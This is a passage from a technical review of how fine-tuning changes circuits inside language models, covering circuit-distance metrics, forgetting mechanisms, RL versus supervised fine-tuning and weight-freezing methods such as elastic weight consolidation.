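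Fine-tuning the network again, on a task that needs the hidden ability, can show whether the ability was lost or only hidden. A network that had lost it would have to learn it again, but in the study the ability came back after only a few small updates to the weights. The workshop version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, lists pruning parts of the network and probing its activations as the main tools. Jain and colleagues also analyzed language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, as a more realistic check.

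This kind of persistence can reassure a developer who wants to keep an ability. But if the wanted behaviour is itself the wrapper, as the researchers suggest may be true of safety training, later fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could remove it.

### Stable nodes and changing edges

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that the early studies had mostly chosen tasks the base model could already do, such as the name task in GPT-2. Developers usually fine-tune a model on tasks it does badly, which might require larger changes to its circuits.

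They therefore built five kinds of arithmetic problem on which their models initially had low accuracy, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and extracted a circuit at each of several checkpoints, using edge attribution patching with averaged gradients and keeping the top 5% of edges. They also ran comparisons on two larger open models. Faithfulness was above 80% on most tasks, both before and after training. It could be high even before training, when the model got most answers wrong, because a circuit that reproduces the model's mistakes also scores well.

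To measure how much a circuit changed, they defined a change rate:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (changes from checkpoint t to checkpoint t+1) / S₀ × 100%

Here n is the number of steps between checkpoints, the sum runs over those steps, and S₀ is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The number of changes fell as training went on, so the circuit was settling into a new form.

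It's no surprise that nodes look more stable than edges, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and fine-tuning replaces 19 of them, the head still counts as unchanged. The change rate also measures turnover, so an edge that drops out at one checkpoint and returns at the next counts as two changes, even though the circuit ends up the same. Edges close to the 5% cut-off could do this often.

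Some evidence suggests that the edge changes matter for learning. Wang and colleagues gave a higher LoRA rank, and so more trainable parameters, to the layers whose edges changed most. This method beat standard LoRA with a similar number of parameters by 2.46% on average.

### Measuring how far a circuit moves

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed record of circuits during fine-tuning in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, for ten passes through the training data and examined the circuit at 20 points in each pass. They let every weight change. The training loss combined the new task with a second task that the model was supposed to retain, usually a set of school science questions.

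They used unusually fine nodes, counting each weight matrix separately, with four in every attention head and two in every MLP layer. The effect of an edge e is the size of the change in the model's output logits when the researchers patch that edge:

I(e) = |L(x with e patched) − L(x)|

Circuit Distance compares these effects between two states of the model, θ before training and θ′ at some later point:

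CD = Σ |I(e) in θ − I(e) in θ′|

The sum runs over all edges and is scaled by the largest observed range of I, so that tasks with large and small logits are comparable. A distance of zero means that every edge matters exactly as much as it did before.

Circuit Stability concerns one state of the model at a time. The researchers draw two random samples, s and s′, each 20% of the task's data, extract a circuit from each, and rank the edges by effect in both:

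CS = average of ρ(C from s, C from s′)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is one when two rankings agree completely and zero when they are unrelated. High stability means the model uses the same edges for different examples of the task. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has consolidated the mechanism.

They read a large distance as migration, meaning that the task has moved to other components. But the distance also grows when an existing circuit gets stronger. Suppose three edges have effects of 4, 2 and 0. If training changes these to 0, 2 and 4, the task has moved, and the distance before scaling is 8. If training changes them to 6, 3 and 0, the distance is still 3, although the circuit uses the same edges in the same order of importance.

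In Mistral-7B, fine-tuning changed the circuits less for tasks the model already did well than for those it did badly. The first three tasks in the table had an accuracy above 70% before training, and the last three below 40%. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a pronoun that fits a name | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Judging the sentiment of a phrase | 1.12 | 0.66 |
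| Working out what a sentence refers to | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Matching a pronoun to its subject ("girls", "themselves") | 1.89 | 0.98 |

Attention parts changed more than MLP parts on every task but the first. The researchers also repeated the fine-tuning on the three easier tasks using only examples that the model already answered correctly. The circuits still changed by similar amounts, and accuracy fell by three to seven points.

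Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between attention and MLPs to the roles they are thought to play. Attention heads are thought to handle skills, such as repeating a pattern seen earlier in the text, while MLPs store facts. MLPs also have many more parameters, which might make their contents harder to change. To test the idea, they compared two skill tasks (completing a repeated name and reversing a list) with two factual ones. Attention parts moved by 1.5 to 1.6 units in the skill tasks and by 1.1 to 1.2 in the factual tasks.

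The paper describes the effect of the skill tasks on MLP distance as negligible, which is inconsistent with its own figures. MLP parts moved by 0.84 and 0.74 in the skill tasks but only 0.46 and 0.41 in the factual ones. In all four tasks, attention parts moved two to three times as far as MLP parts. This ratio may be partly due to the number of matrices, because the formula adds up changes over edges without dividing by their number, and each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 heads, hence 128 attention matrices, but only two MLP matrices. The stability scores, which don't depend on a sum, also suggest that attention parts changed more. Across the four tasks, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 for attention parts and from 0.76 to 0.95 for MLP parts.

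In other experiments, raising the number of examples of the name task from 500 to 100,000 left the distance almost unchanged (1.57 and 1.50 for attention parts) but made the circuits more stable. As the number of tasks the model had to retain rose from none to ten, the attention distance of the new task's circuit rose from 1.43 to 1.85, while the accuracy gained on that task fell from 39 to 23 points. Retaining more tasks seems to have pushed the new task's circuit further from its starting point, though the researchers measured only that circuit in this experiment.

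They conclude that a circuit map made before training is a poor guide to which components will matter afterwards. This fits their finding that, on arithmetic, updating only a located circuit did little better than updating random components.

### Retraining for masked diffusion

Fine-tuning can also change how a model generates text. Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate one token at a time, using only the tokens that came before. A masked diffusion model starts with a stretch of masked positions and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Since training one from scratch is expensive, developers often convert an existing autoregressive model by training it further on the diffusion objective.

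Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models with the ones they came from. Dream-Base-7B derives from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B from LLaMA-2-7B. For each task they took 500 examples that both members of a pair answered correctly, and kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effects in each model. They measured edge overlap as shared edges divided by all edges in either set. They also measured depth with a centre of gravity:

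CoG = Σ l × A(l) / Σ A(l)

where l is the layer number and A(l) is the total effect attributed to components in that layer. A lower value means that the important computation happens earlier in the network.

They predicted that tasks solvable from left to right, such as the name task and completing a span of years with a later year, would keep their old circuits. Two other tasks require the whole sequence at once. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in semantic infilling, it must supply a missing phrase that fits the text on both sides.

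| Task | Qwen to Dream: overlap | Qwen to Dream: depth | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: overlap | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

The depth figures fit the prediction well. On Countdown and infilling, the important computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs, and this held for every circuit size tested between 50 and 1,000 edges. On the name task, the important computation moved slightly later.

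The overlap figures are harder to interpret. Kong and colleagues describe the name task as largely preserved, but an overlap of 0.193 means the two models share only about 320 of their 1,000 edges, and the LLaMA pair shares about 160. Infilling, which they describe as reorganised, has a higher overlap than the name task in the Qwen pair. Their ablation is better evidence for preservation. Removing the shared edges cut accuracy on the name task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen non-shared edges left it at about 92%. The task seems to depend heavily on a minority of the old edges.

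This is more drastic than the usual fine-tuning. The objective, the training data and the way the model generates text all differ between the members of each pair, so the experiment can't show which difference moved the circuits.

### Traces on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also change a circuit's inputs without rewiring the circuit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) looked for such changes in 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The models came from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

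They ran each base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the base model's residual stream from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over the samples, separately for each of the first five token positions. The resulting vector δ at each position is the average shift that fine-tuning causes there.

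δ reflected the training topic, though it should have been close to zero or meaningless if fine-tuning affected only relevant text. When the researchers translated δ into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that topic, depending on the model. When they added a scaled-up δ to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions, the model produced text resembling its training data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general topic of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

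Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every document in a narrow dataset shares the same theme, so the model can lower its loss by signalling that theme constantly, whatever the input. They tested this by undoing the shift in the fine-tuned model:

h̃ = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

The matrix P extracts the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I is the identity matrix. The formula replaces that part of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's and keeps the rest. After this replacement, the models predicted their fine-tuning data worse. The Qwen and Llama models also predicted ordinary text slightly better, so the shift had been harming their predictions on ordinary text. In the Gemma model, replacing activations along almost any direction did damage, so that part of the test was inconclusive.

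Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift. Even one unrelated document for every ten reduced it considerably, although one Llama model then learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces.

The experiment did not examine circuits, but its result implies that a circuit in the later layers would receive a different input even on text unrelated to the new task. This may be harmless, since a shift in a direction that a component doesn't read may not affect it. Whether it is harmless for a given circuit has to be tested, and the risk is greatest when the fine-tuning data all concern one subject.

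### Why the findings differ

Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict to initial ability, and the distances in Mistral-7B support this explanation. But Llama-7B had not mastered the box task before fine-tuning either, and its circuit survived as its accuracy rose from 66% to 82%.

A more important difference may be what the models trained on. Prakash and colleagues tracked a circuit for following the contents of boxes while the models learned arithmetic and conversation. Wang's and Chen's groups tracked the circuit for the task the model was being trained to do, so the loss directly affected the computation they were studying. Someone who wants to preserve a refusal circuit while teaching a model contract law is in a situation like the one Prakash's group studied, so the alarming results may overstate the danger for them. But the entity-tracking study is a single case, and the circuits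 in the diffusion models changed a great deal even though those models did not train specifically on the test tasks.

Changing the training objective, as in masked diffusion, seems to affect circuits more than training for longer. Training Mistral-7B on two hundred times as many examples barely changed the distance, and the turnover in Wang and colleagues' circuits was greatest at the start. The entity-tracking circuit survived both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

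Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the level of description. In the entity-tracking result, the original 72 heads recover at least 88% of the accuracy of each fine-tuned model, which suggests that the circuit was preserved. But the new circuits in Goat and FLoat have 175 heads, so their node overlap with the original is at most 72/175, or 0.41, and edge overlap would probably be lower still. Circuit Distance would also count the improvement in the value fetchers as change, though they still do the same job.

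Chen and colleagues did not test whether the original circuit, running alone in the fine-tuned model, could still do the task. A large distance could therefore mean either that fine-tuning replaced the circuit or that it kept the circuit and added to it.

### How extraction choices change the answer

Even at one level of description, the result can depend on details that papers often leave out. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The two models were trained separately, but the same problem applies when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning.

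Sheng and Fu scored each attention head by its number of connections in the circuit, selected the top ten heads in each model, and measured an overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had the same score, and the program broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered heads first. Two models with many ties would therefore tend to pick the same heads whether or not those heads did anything similar. When they broke the ties at random, keeping the models, circuits and scores the same, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

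They also compared groups of connections instead of heads. The overlap was 0.163, but a random baseline that took the scores into account gave 0.155, so the result was not evidence of a shared circuit. High overlaps can also be misleading. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by about 0.8, but random selections of the same size overlapped by about 0.75, so the high overlap does not show that extraction is highly repeatable.

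Any claim that fine-tuning moved a circuit needs two reference points: the overlap expected by chance, and the overlap between circuits extracted from the unchanged model on two different data samples. The second is needed because an extraction method whose results vary between samples will show movement even when the circuit has not changed. Chen and colleagues' stability scores suggest that this second overlap can be low. For arithmetic, the attention-edge rankings from two samples run through the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B had a correlation of only 0.45, and the Circuit Distance formula does not subtract that disagreement.

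Sheng and Fu recommend that every circuit study state what kind of circuit it extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, how it scored components and broke ties, its random baseline, how it represented attention heads, and the level at which it compared circuits.

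## How circuit damage relates to forgetting

Fine-tuning can change a circuit without harming the behaviour it supports, and a model can lose an ability even though the old circuit still works. To show that circuit damage causes forgetting, researchers need to explain how training on one task affects another and provide evidence that the lost ability depended on what the training changed.

### How an update for one task changes another

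Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. When fine-tuning corrects the layer's output for a new input, it changes W slightly, and the corrected W also applies to every old input. For one step of gradient descent, the output for an old input changes by

−η δ (x_new · x_old)

Here η is the step size and δ is the error signal, the direction of output change that increases the loss on the new input. The dot product measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they are perpendicular, the old output stays the same. If both have length one and an overlap of 0.3, the old output receives 30% of the correction meant for the new one. This helps when both tasks require similar outputs. When they don't, it does harm, which is called gradient interference.

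A network that has learned the old task is partly protected from forgetting it because its loss is at a minimum, where small weight changes have little effect. But the loss rises much more steeply in some directions than in others. Suppose the old loss is 50a² + 0.5b², where a and b are two weights measured from their best values. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while moving b equally far adds only 0.005. Trained networks have very few steep directions, so a random update would mostly miss them.

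Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that training on a new task changes a network disproportionately along the steepest directions of the old task's loss. They trained three kinds of image network on some classes of pictures, then on others. Nearly 10% of the new-task update, measured by squared length, fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions, compared with about 0.06% for a random update. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

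They split the resulting damage into three factors:

increase in old loss ≈ ½ × α × ‖Δθ‖² × S

Δθ is the total change in the weights, S is the average curvature of the old loss over all directions, and α is how many times greater that curvature is along the actual update than on average. In the experiments α was around 1,000, so a random change of the same size would have done almost no harm. The formula tracked the actual damage best at the start of the new training and missed some of it later.

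Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the old weights. In a network of several layers, the error signal for one layer passes through the matrices of all the others. Training on the old task with weight decay leaves matrices that pass a few directions strongly and almost block the rest. These matrices determine both which weight changes most affect the old task and which changes training on the new task makes, so both end up in the same small set of directions. In their tests, alignment stayed at the minimum in a single-layer network, which has no other matrices for the signal to pass through, and grew with depth.

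The proof covers only linear networks, the first update, and new data made by randomly rotating the old data. The experiments used small networks. Still, methods that steer updates away from the steep directions also reduced forgetting, which supports the view that movement along those directions causes it. Steep directions plausibly involve the weights a network relies on most, so a circuit may change more than chance would suggest, but Peng and colleagues did not locate any circuits.

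### When features overlap

Superposition creates a similar problem between features. Suppose the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.3, and fine-tuning adds 10 units to the residual stream along one of them. A later component that reads the other feature by projecting onto its direction then receives 3 extra units, even if the input doesn't contain that feature. Strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens features whose directions overlap with it, including some that never appear in the training data. This effect follows from the geometry alone, but how much it matters in a real model depends on whether other contributions cancel it, as they normally do for the interference weights in Turner and colleagues' tiny model.

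A stronger feature also makes its neighbours harder to read. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe this with a feature's allocated capacity, a measure of how much of its direction it has to itself:

C(i) = (φ(i) · φ(i))² / Σ (φ(i) · φ(j))²

where φ(i) is the vector that encodes feature i and the sum runs over all features j, including i. A feature that overlaps with nothing has a capacity of one. Two features of length one with an overlap of 0.6 each have a capacity of 1/1.36, or 0.74. If fine-tuning doubles the length of one, its own capacity rises to 0.92 and its neighbour's falls to 0.41, even though the neighbour's vector hasn't changed.

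In a toy model where a readout vector combines features into a predicted label, training on a new task moves each feature that is active in that task along the new readout's direction and leaves inactive features where they are. Old features are therefore safe if the new task never activates them, unless the optimizer also shrinks unused weights. They are most at risk when the new task activates them but uses them in the opposite way. In simulations with five tasks in a row, forgetting was worst when every task activated the same features but each relied on different ones. Adding readouts or layers made it worse, and adding layers caused some forgetting even between tasks with no features in common.

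That safe case is probably rare in language models, since Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks share many heads and MLP layers.

### Erased or unreadable

Masip and colleagues distinguish losing a feature's capacity from losing the ability to read it. Suppose a layer encodes "yellow" along one direction and a later component reads that direction. If fine-tuning rotates the feature by 90 degrees, the component can no longer detect it, but the layer still encodes "yellow" as cleanly as before, and adjusting the component would restore the ability. If the feature instead shrinks into the noise from its neighbours, no later layer can fully recover it. Accuracy would drop by the same amount in both cases.

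Older experiments mostly suggested that forgotten knowledge stays in the network but becomes unreadable. In Jain and colleagues' 2023 study, hidden abilities came back after a few small updates. Palit, Draye and colleagues, whose experiments are described below, cite a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues in which changing the prompt was enough to restore lost capabilities. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reproduced, in a controlled setting, a pattern seen when models lose safety training. Accuracy on the old task dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, which seems too fast for the knowledge to have disappeared. The researchers tried to recover the old task from every checkpoint and concluded that the knowledge was still there. Recovery by retraining is weaker evidence of this than recovery by prompting, since the retraining may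 teach the model something. To test fairly whether knowledge survived, the retraining examples must not contain the facts being tested.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to restore forgotten abilities without retraining. A function vector is a compact summary of a task inside a model. To compute one, they gave the model several worked examples of a task, found the ten attention heads whose outputs contributed most to correct answers, and summed those heads' average outputs. They then fine-tuned four open chat models on sequences of language tasks.

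As accuracy on an old task fell, its function vector usually drifted away from the original. Adding the original vector back into one layer while the model answered raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, by an average of 7.3 points in one series of models. Subtracting the new task's vector also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them, so the model no longer picks the right function for the input. The reported gains are somewhat overstated because they tried five layers and reported the best. Recovery was also only partial, so some of the old functions may have been erased.

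They noticed that some abilities came back without any help. In one Llama 2 model, the score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after two new tasks and reached 122% after two more. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such a rebound can happen. They trained a transformer on invented biographical facts, such as a person's hometown and employer, divided into sets A and B. They then fine-tuned it only on facts about new people. When the answers to the new facts overlapped with those of both sets, recall of both declined slowly. When the answers overlapped only with those of B, recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered although no fact from A reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded.

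They reproduced the pattern in a two-layer network that stores facts as pairs of keys (the people) and values (the answers). All keys share a common part of strength α, and each also has a part of its own. By the overlap rule above, each new fact pushes the internal vectors of all old facts, and what the pushes have in common adds up:

rate of change of an old fact's vector ≈ −α × (average error signal of the new facts)

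Every old fact therefore shifts in the same direction, towards the answers that are common among the new facts. The network then normalizes each vector, dividing it by its length. If a fact's own part has length 1 and the shared shift is perpendicular to it with length 3, the own part shrinks to 1/√10, or about 0.32, of the normalized vector, and the shift dominates. The differences between old facts remain, but the shift hides them. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift hides the differences between them as well, so training undoes it and the old facts reappear. Without the normalization step, the old facts never came back. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow erosion.

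Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by intervention. Subtracting the shared shift removed the collapse in a transformer trained on the synthetic biographies. In a pretrained language model, deleting a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. Without intervention, that model recovered its recall only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to their answers, so spontaneous recovery is unreliable. Their result also suggests that a constant shift like the one Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning could hide an ability whose circuit is undamaged.

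A case study on images points the other way. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes in sequence, with a separate classifier for each pair. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of latents. As accuracy on the old pairs fell, the vectors for their important features got shorter but did not crowd together much. Rebuilding the old classifiers to match the features' new directions restored accuracy on the first pair but barely helped with the others, so the researchers attribute the forgetting more to fading features than to misreading by the classifiers.

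They call this evidence preliminary. The rebuilt classifiers relied on the crosscoder's approximate features, and a classifier trained on old examples might have recovered more. Two earlier layers also gained capacity over successive tasks, so some of the information may have survived lower in the network, where retraining the later layers could reach it. The sudden losses in language models look mostly recoverable and the slow ones less so, but the evidence comes from different kinds of models and from tests that vary greatly in strength.

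### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train dozens of copies of the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. At equal scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on other benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially.

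They explain the gap by how far each method moves the model's answers. Because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, while SFT can pull the model far from it. They measured this distance with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence from the base model on the new task predicted forgetting, with a simple curve accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models.

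The image network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any odd digit counted as a correct answer for an odd image, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the network on the correct labels closest to the base model's own predictions, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The algorithm therefore affected forgetting only through the answers used in training.

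Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference inside the network. They trained the same Qwen model on science questions and searched for a circuit of attention heads in the base model, the SFT model and the reinforcement-learning model. They used a method called differential binary masking:

1. Pair each chemistry question with an altered version that has a different answer key, molecule or type of question.
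2. Run the model on both and record the output of every head.
3. Give each head h a mask value m between 0 and 1, and replace its output with (1 − m) × its output on the original question + m × its output on the altered one.
4. Train the mask values to make the model give the answer that the swap should produce, with a penalty on the sum of the masks, and gradually push each value to 0 or 1.

The heads with a mask of one form the circuit, because swapping their outputs is enough to change the answer. The circuit had 297 heads in the base model, 265 after SFT and 296 after reinforcement learning. SFT kept about 52% of the base circuit's heads and reinforcement learning about 68%. All three circuits had a faithfulness slightly above one on the science task.

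The reinforcement-learning model also diverged more from the base model's outputs than the SFT model did, yet Rojas Nunez and colleagues say it retained more of its earlier abilities. They suggest that preserving circuits may explain retention better than staying close to the base model's outputs. This conflicts less directly with Shenfeld and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because they measured divergence on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. A model can also change the wording of its answers, or its confidence in them, without getting more of them wrong.

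### How much the circuit comparison shows

The model has 576 attention heads, so each of these circuits contains about half of them. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include about 46% of the base circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include about 51%.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Base heads kept | Kept by chance | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% | 6 points |
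| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 68% | 51% | 17 points |

After reinforcement learning, the circuit still shares about 49 more heads with the original than chance would give, compared with about 18 after SFT. But roughly 5 of the 16 points between them come from the larger size of the reinforcement learning circuit. The SFT result is also hard to interpret. Its overlap is barely above chance, which could mean that SFT rebuilt the computation or that the masking method picks a rather different half of the heads every time. Running the search twice on the unchanged base model would distinguish these explanations, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report doing so. They also give 59.0% and 72.5% for the runs with high scores on the new task, without reconciling these with 52% and 68%.

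A more basic problem is that they found the circuits on the science task, which the models were learning, so one would expect its circuit to change. Forgetting concerns other abilities, such as common-sense reasoning, following instructions and writing code, and those may depend on different heads. They also don't give benchmark scores for those abilities, so a reader can't check whether the models that kept more heads kept more skills, or by how much.

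The two training methods also started from different models. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If SFT had already reduced the overlap to 52%, reinforcement learning must have restored old heads rather than protected them. That might be true, since the facts in Palit and colleagues' study also returned without any training on them. But the figure that tracks the two runs starts both at 100% of the base circuit, which doesn't fit the description of reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model.

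Heads that mattered more to the model were no more likely than others to change their mask values under SFT (correlation −0.125) or reinforcement learning (0.022). If fine-tuning mainly changed the most sensitive parts of the network, as Peng and colleagues' results might suggest, one would expect a clear correlation. But heads are much coarser than directions in weight space, and this study leaves out the MLP layers.

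These results come from one model and one new task, as Rojas Nunez and colleagues acknowledge. The results are compatible with reinforcement learning preserving circuits, but they don't show that this is why models trained this way forget less.

### What would show that circuit damage causes forgetting

In a convincing test, researchers would first locate the circuits for the base model's old abilities, such as choosing sentence endings, and repeat the search on a second sample. They would then fine-tune several copies of that model, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning, until all reached the same score on the new task. If circuit damage causes forgetting, the abilities whose circuits work worst after fine-tuning should decline most, even among models with equal KL divergence from the base model.

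Damage in such a test has to mean loss of function. Counting shared heads measures this poorly, and so does Circuit Distance, which also grows when a circuit gets stronger. Running the old circuit alone inside the fine-tuned model, as Prakash and colleagues did for entity tracking, would be a better measure.

Circuit damage and forgetting could be correlated because some third change causes both. To test this, researchers could restore the circuit's original weights in the fine-tuned model and leave the rest unchanged. If the damage causes the forgetting, the old ability should return, but not when they restore the same number of weights elsewhere. The model should also keep most of what it learned in fine-tuning, since undoing enough of the fine-tuning would bring back any ability. Unlike cross-model activation patching, restoring weights does not carry over changes from upstream. Copying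 the circuit's fine-tuned weights into the base model should make the ability worse.

Shenfeld and colleagues' odd-and-even task could also test whether circuit preservation explains why some training methods cause less forgetting than others. On that task, SFT on the labels closest to the base model's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. If the explanation is right, SFT on those labels should also do less damage to the old task's circuit than reinforcement learning does.

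The experiments on hidden knowledge show how to recognize forgetting that circuit damage did not cause. If an old ability returns when researchers subtract a shared shift or add back a function vector, without changing the circuit's weights, then the circuit could still work, but it was receiving the wrong input or later layers were processing its output incorrectly. Freezing its weights would not have saved the ability.

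## Freezing the weights of a circuit

To freeze a weight, a developer discards every update to it during fine-tuning. Researchers use freezing in two ways. In protective freezing, they locate the circuit behind an existing behaviour, freeze it, and train the rest of the network. In targeted updating, they locate the circuit for the new task, train only that, and freeze everything else.

If an attention head belongs to both the old behaviour's circuit and the new task's circuit, protective freezing keeps its weights fixed, so the model has to learn the new task without changing the head. Targeted updating trains the head, which may damage the old behaviour. Such conflicts are probably common, because circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily in Li and Subramani's study.

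Protective freezing requires the old circuit to keep working while the network around it changes, and targeted updating requires researchers to identify before training which components the new task will use.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Protective freezing descends from elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). The method lets every weight change, but it makes changes to important weights expensive by adding a penalty to the training loss:

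loss = L(new) + (λ/2) × Σ F(i) × (θ(i) − θ*(i))²

L(new) is the loss on the new task, θ(i) is the current value of weight i, θ*(i) is its value before the new training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F(i) is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's old predictions depend on that weight. To compute it, one squares the gradient of the answer's log-probability on each old example and averages the squares.

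Squaring the gradients matters because in a trained network they largely cancel out across examples. Suppose the gradients on two old examples are +10 and −10 for weight a, and +1 and −1 for weight b. Both pairs average zero, but their squares average 100 for a and 1 for b. With λ set to 1, the penalty is 50a² + 0.5b², with both weights measured from their old values. This equals the old loss in the earlier example of steep and shallow directions. The model therefore trains against an approximation of the old loss without the old data.

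The approximation is good only near the old weights. It also treats each weight separately, so it misses cases where two changes are harmless alone but damaging together.

Freezing some of a network's weights is equivalent to putting an infinite penalty on changing them and no penalty on changing the others. A developer can therefore use Fisher scores to decide which weights to freeze.

### How a frozen neuron's input changes

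A frozen circuit computes the same function of its inputs as before, but other parts of the network supply those inputs. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, writes out what this means for a neuron in a transformer. Leaving out normalization, a neuron in layer ℓ computes

a = w · (e + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ−1) + M(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ))

Here w is the neuron's vector of input weights, e is the original token vector, and A(k) and M(k) are what the attention heads and the MLP in layer k wrote to the residual stream. Freezing the neuron fixes only w. Fine-tuning can still change the other terms, except for e if the token vectors stay the same.

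Aguilar fine-tuned models with a frozen set of neurons and traced where the changes in those neurons' inputs came from. About 49% came from attention, 27% from trainable MLP neurons, and 24% from other frozen neurons. Those other neurons kept the same weights but produced different outputs because their own inputs had changed.

### Cutting the connections into a frozen core

One remedy is to cut every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one. Connections in the other direction can stay, so new computations can still use the old features. Aguilar tested this in VGG-8, a small image network without a residual stream. The network had learned to classify photographs into 20 classes, and the new task was to recognise digits in pictures of house numbers.

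Aguilar froze a chosen share of the neurons, called the core, and selected them in three ways. One was at random, and another was DEFT, an earlier freezing method by Mobahi and Bartlett. The third was a new score called removal-value, which starts from a neuron's capacity c. This is the length of its vector of outgoing weights multiplied by the typical size of its activation (the root mean square). The score is

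Φ = N × c / (E − c)

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and E is their total capacity. In a layer of four neurons with capacities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the scores are about 2.7, 1.7, 1.0 and 0.4. Within one layer, this gives the same ranking as capacity alone. The rest of the formula makes scores comparable between layers, so that a single threshold can decide how many neurons to freeze in each.

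With 55% of the neurons frozen and the connections cut, the removal-value core kept 43.8% accuracy on the photographs and a random core kept 5.4%. With the connections left open, the removal-value core kept only 5.7%. Guessing among 20 classes would give about 5%, so neither a good choice of neurons nor cutting the connections was enough alone. The random core probably failed because cutting the connections removes the trainable neurons' contributions to the core, and a random core is likely to depend on many of them.

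Larger cores also preserved more accuracy. In a separate set of runs with 70% of the neurons frozen and the connections cut, the removal-value core kept 57.3% accuracy and the DEFT core 52.1%, while both reached about 81% on the digits. With 40% frozen, they kept only 18.5% and 13.9%, less than the 32.6% kept by fine-tuning the whole network at one-twentieth of the learning rate. A developer with a small core might therefore do better to fine-tune the whole network at a low learning rate.

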